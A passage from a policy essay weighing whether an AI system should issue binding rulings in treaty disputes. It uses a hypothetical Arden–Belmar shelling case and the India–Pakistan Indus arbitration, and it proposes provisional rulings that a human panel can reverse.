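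| Binding judge | Rules on the breach and applies the penalty | As much as the treaty leaves open | Comply or openly defy the ruling |

An AI system that issues binding rulings may need less discretion than one that only gives advice. Applying a rule that covers every shell crossing a river, for example, would take less discretion than advising on a claim of self-defence.

Applying an instrument may also require more discretion than its users expect. Lafitte agreed with India's general method for calculating pondage but got a lower figure because he assumed a slightly different daily pattern of power generation. An AI system could have done the arithmetic instantly, but India and Pakistan would still have had to agree on that pattern. Once they had agreed, each could have run the calculation itself.

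### The case for a binding ruling

Belmar's generals would want to retaliate for the shelling within hours. A human panel would have to meet, hear both sides and deliberate, and until it ruled, Belmar's government might have nothing but retaliation to offer its voters. An AI judge could rule before dawn and release the $12 million the same morning. If the system could only advise, Arden could delay the payment by disputing the advice.

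Slow decisions also favour whichever side can change the situation while the case is pending. Lino's final decision will come almost eleven years after Pakistan first asked for arbitration, and the court found that India was due to finish most of the disputed concreting at Ratle before then. Human panels also could not hear hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations a year.

The two governments may also be unable to find a human judge they both accept. Every candidate has a nationality and a career, and a government can threaten a judge or block an appointment. The World Bank appointed the chairman of the Indus court, but India still rejected the court. Arden and Belmar could test an AI judge on 1,000 old cases before either state knew which side of the next case it would be on. In experiments, recent models have also applied a clear legal rule far more consistently than human judges.

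These are good reasons to make some rulings binding, but they apply mainly to small, frequent incidents governed by precise rules. If the system favors neither side, its errors tend to even out over many cases, as they do in sport. With $1 million at stake per shell, both governments might tolerate those errors to avoid retaliation. They would be much less likely to tolerate even a small chance of wrongly losing a valley.

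The lack of an acceptable human also doesn't make a machine acceptable. If Belmar won't trust a judge from Arden, it has similar reasons to distrust a model from Arden, however well the model does on the test cases. The two governments could limit the damage from a wrong ruling by making the AI judge's rulings binding at once but provisional. Arden would pay immediately, and a human panel could order a refund with interest within 60 days. The treaty would have to let an outside body fill any empty seats on the panel. Otherwise, Belmar could refuse to appoint anyone and keep money it should not have won.
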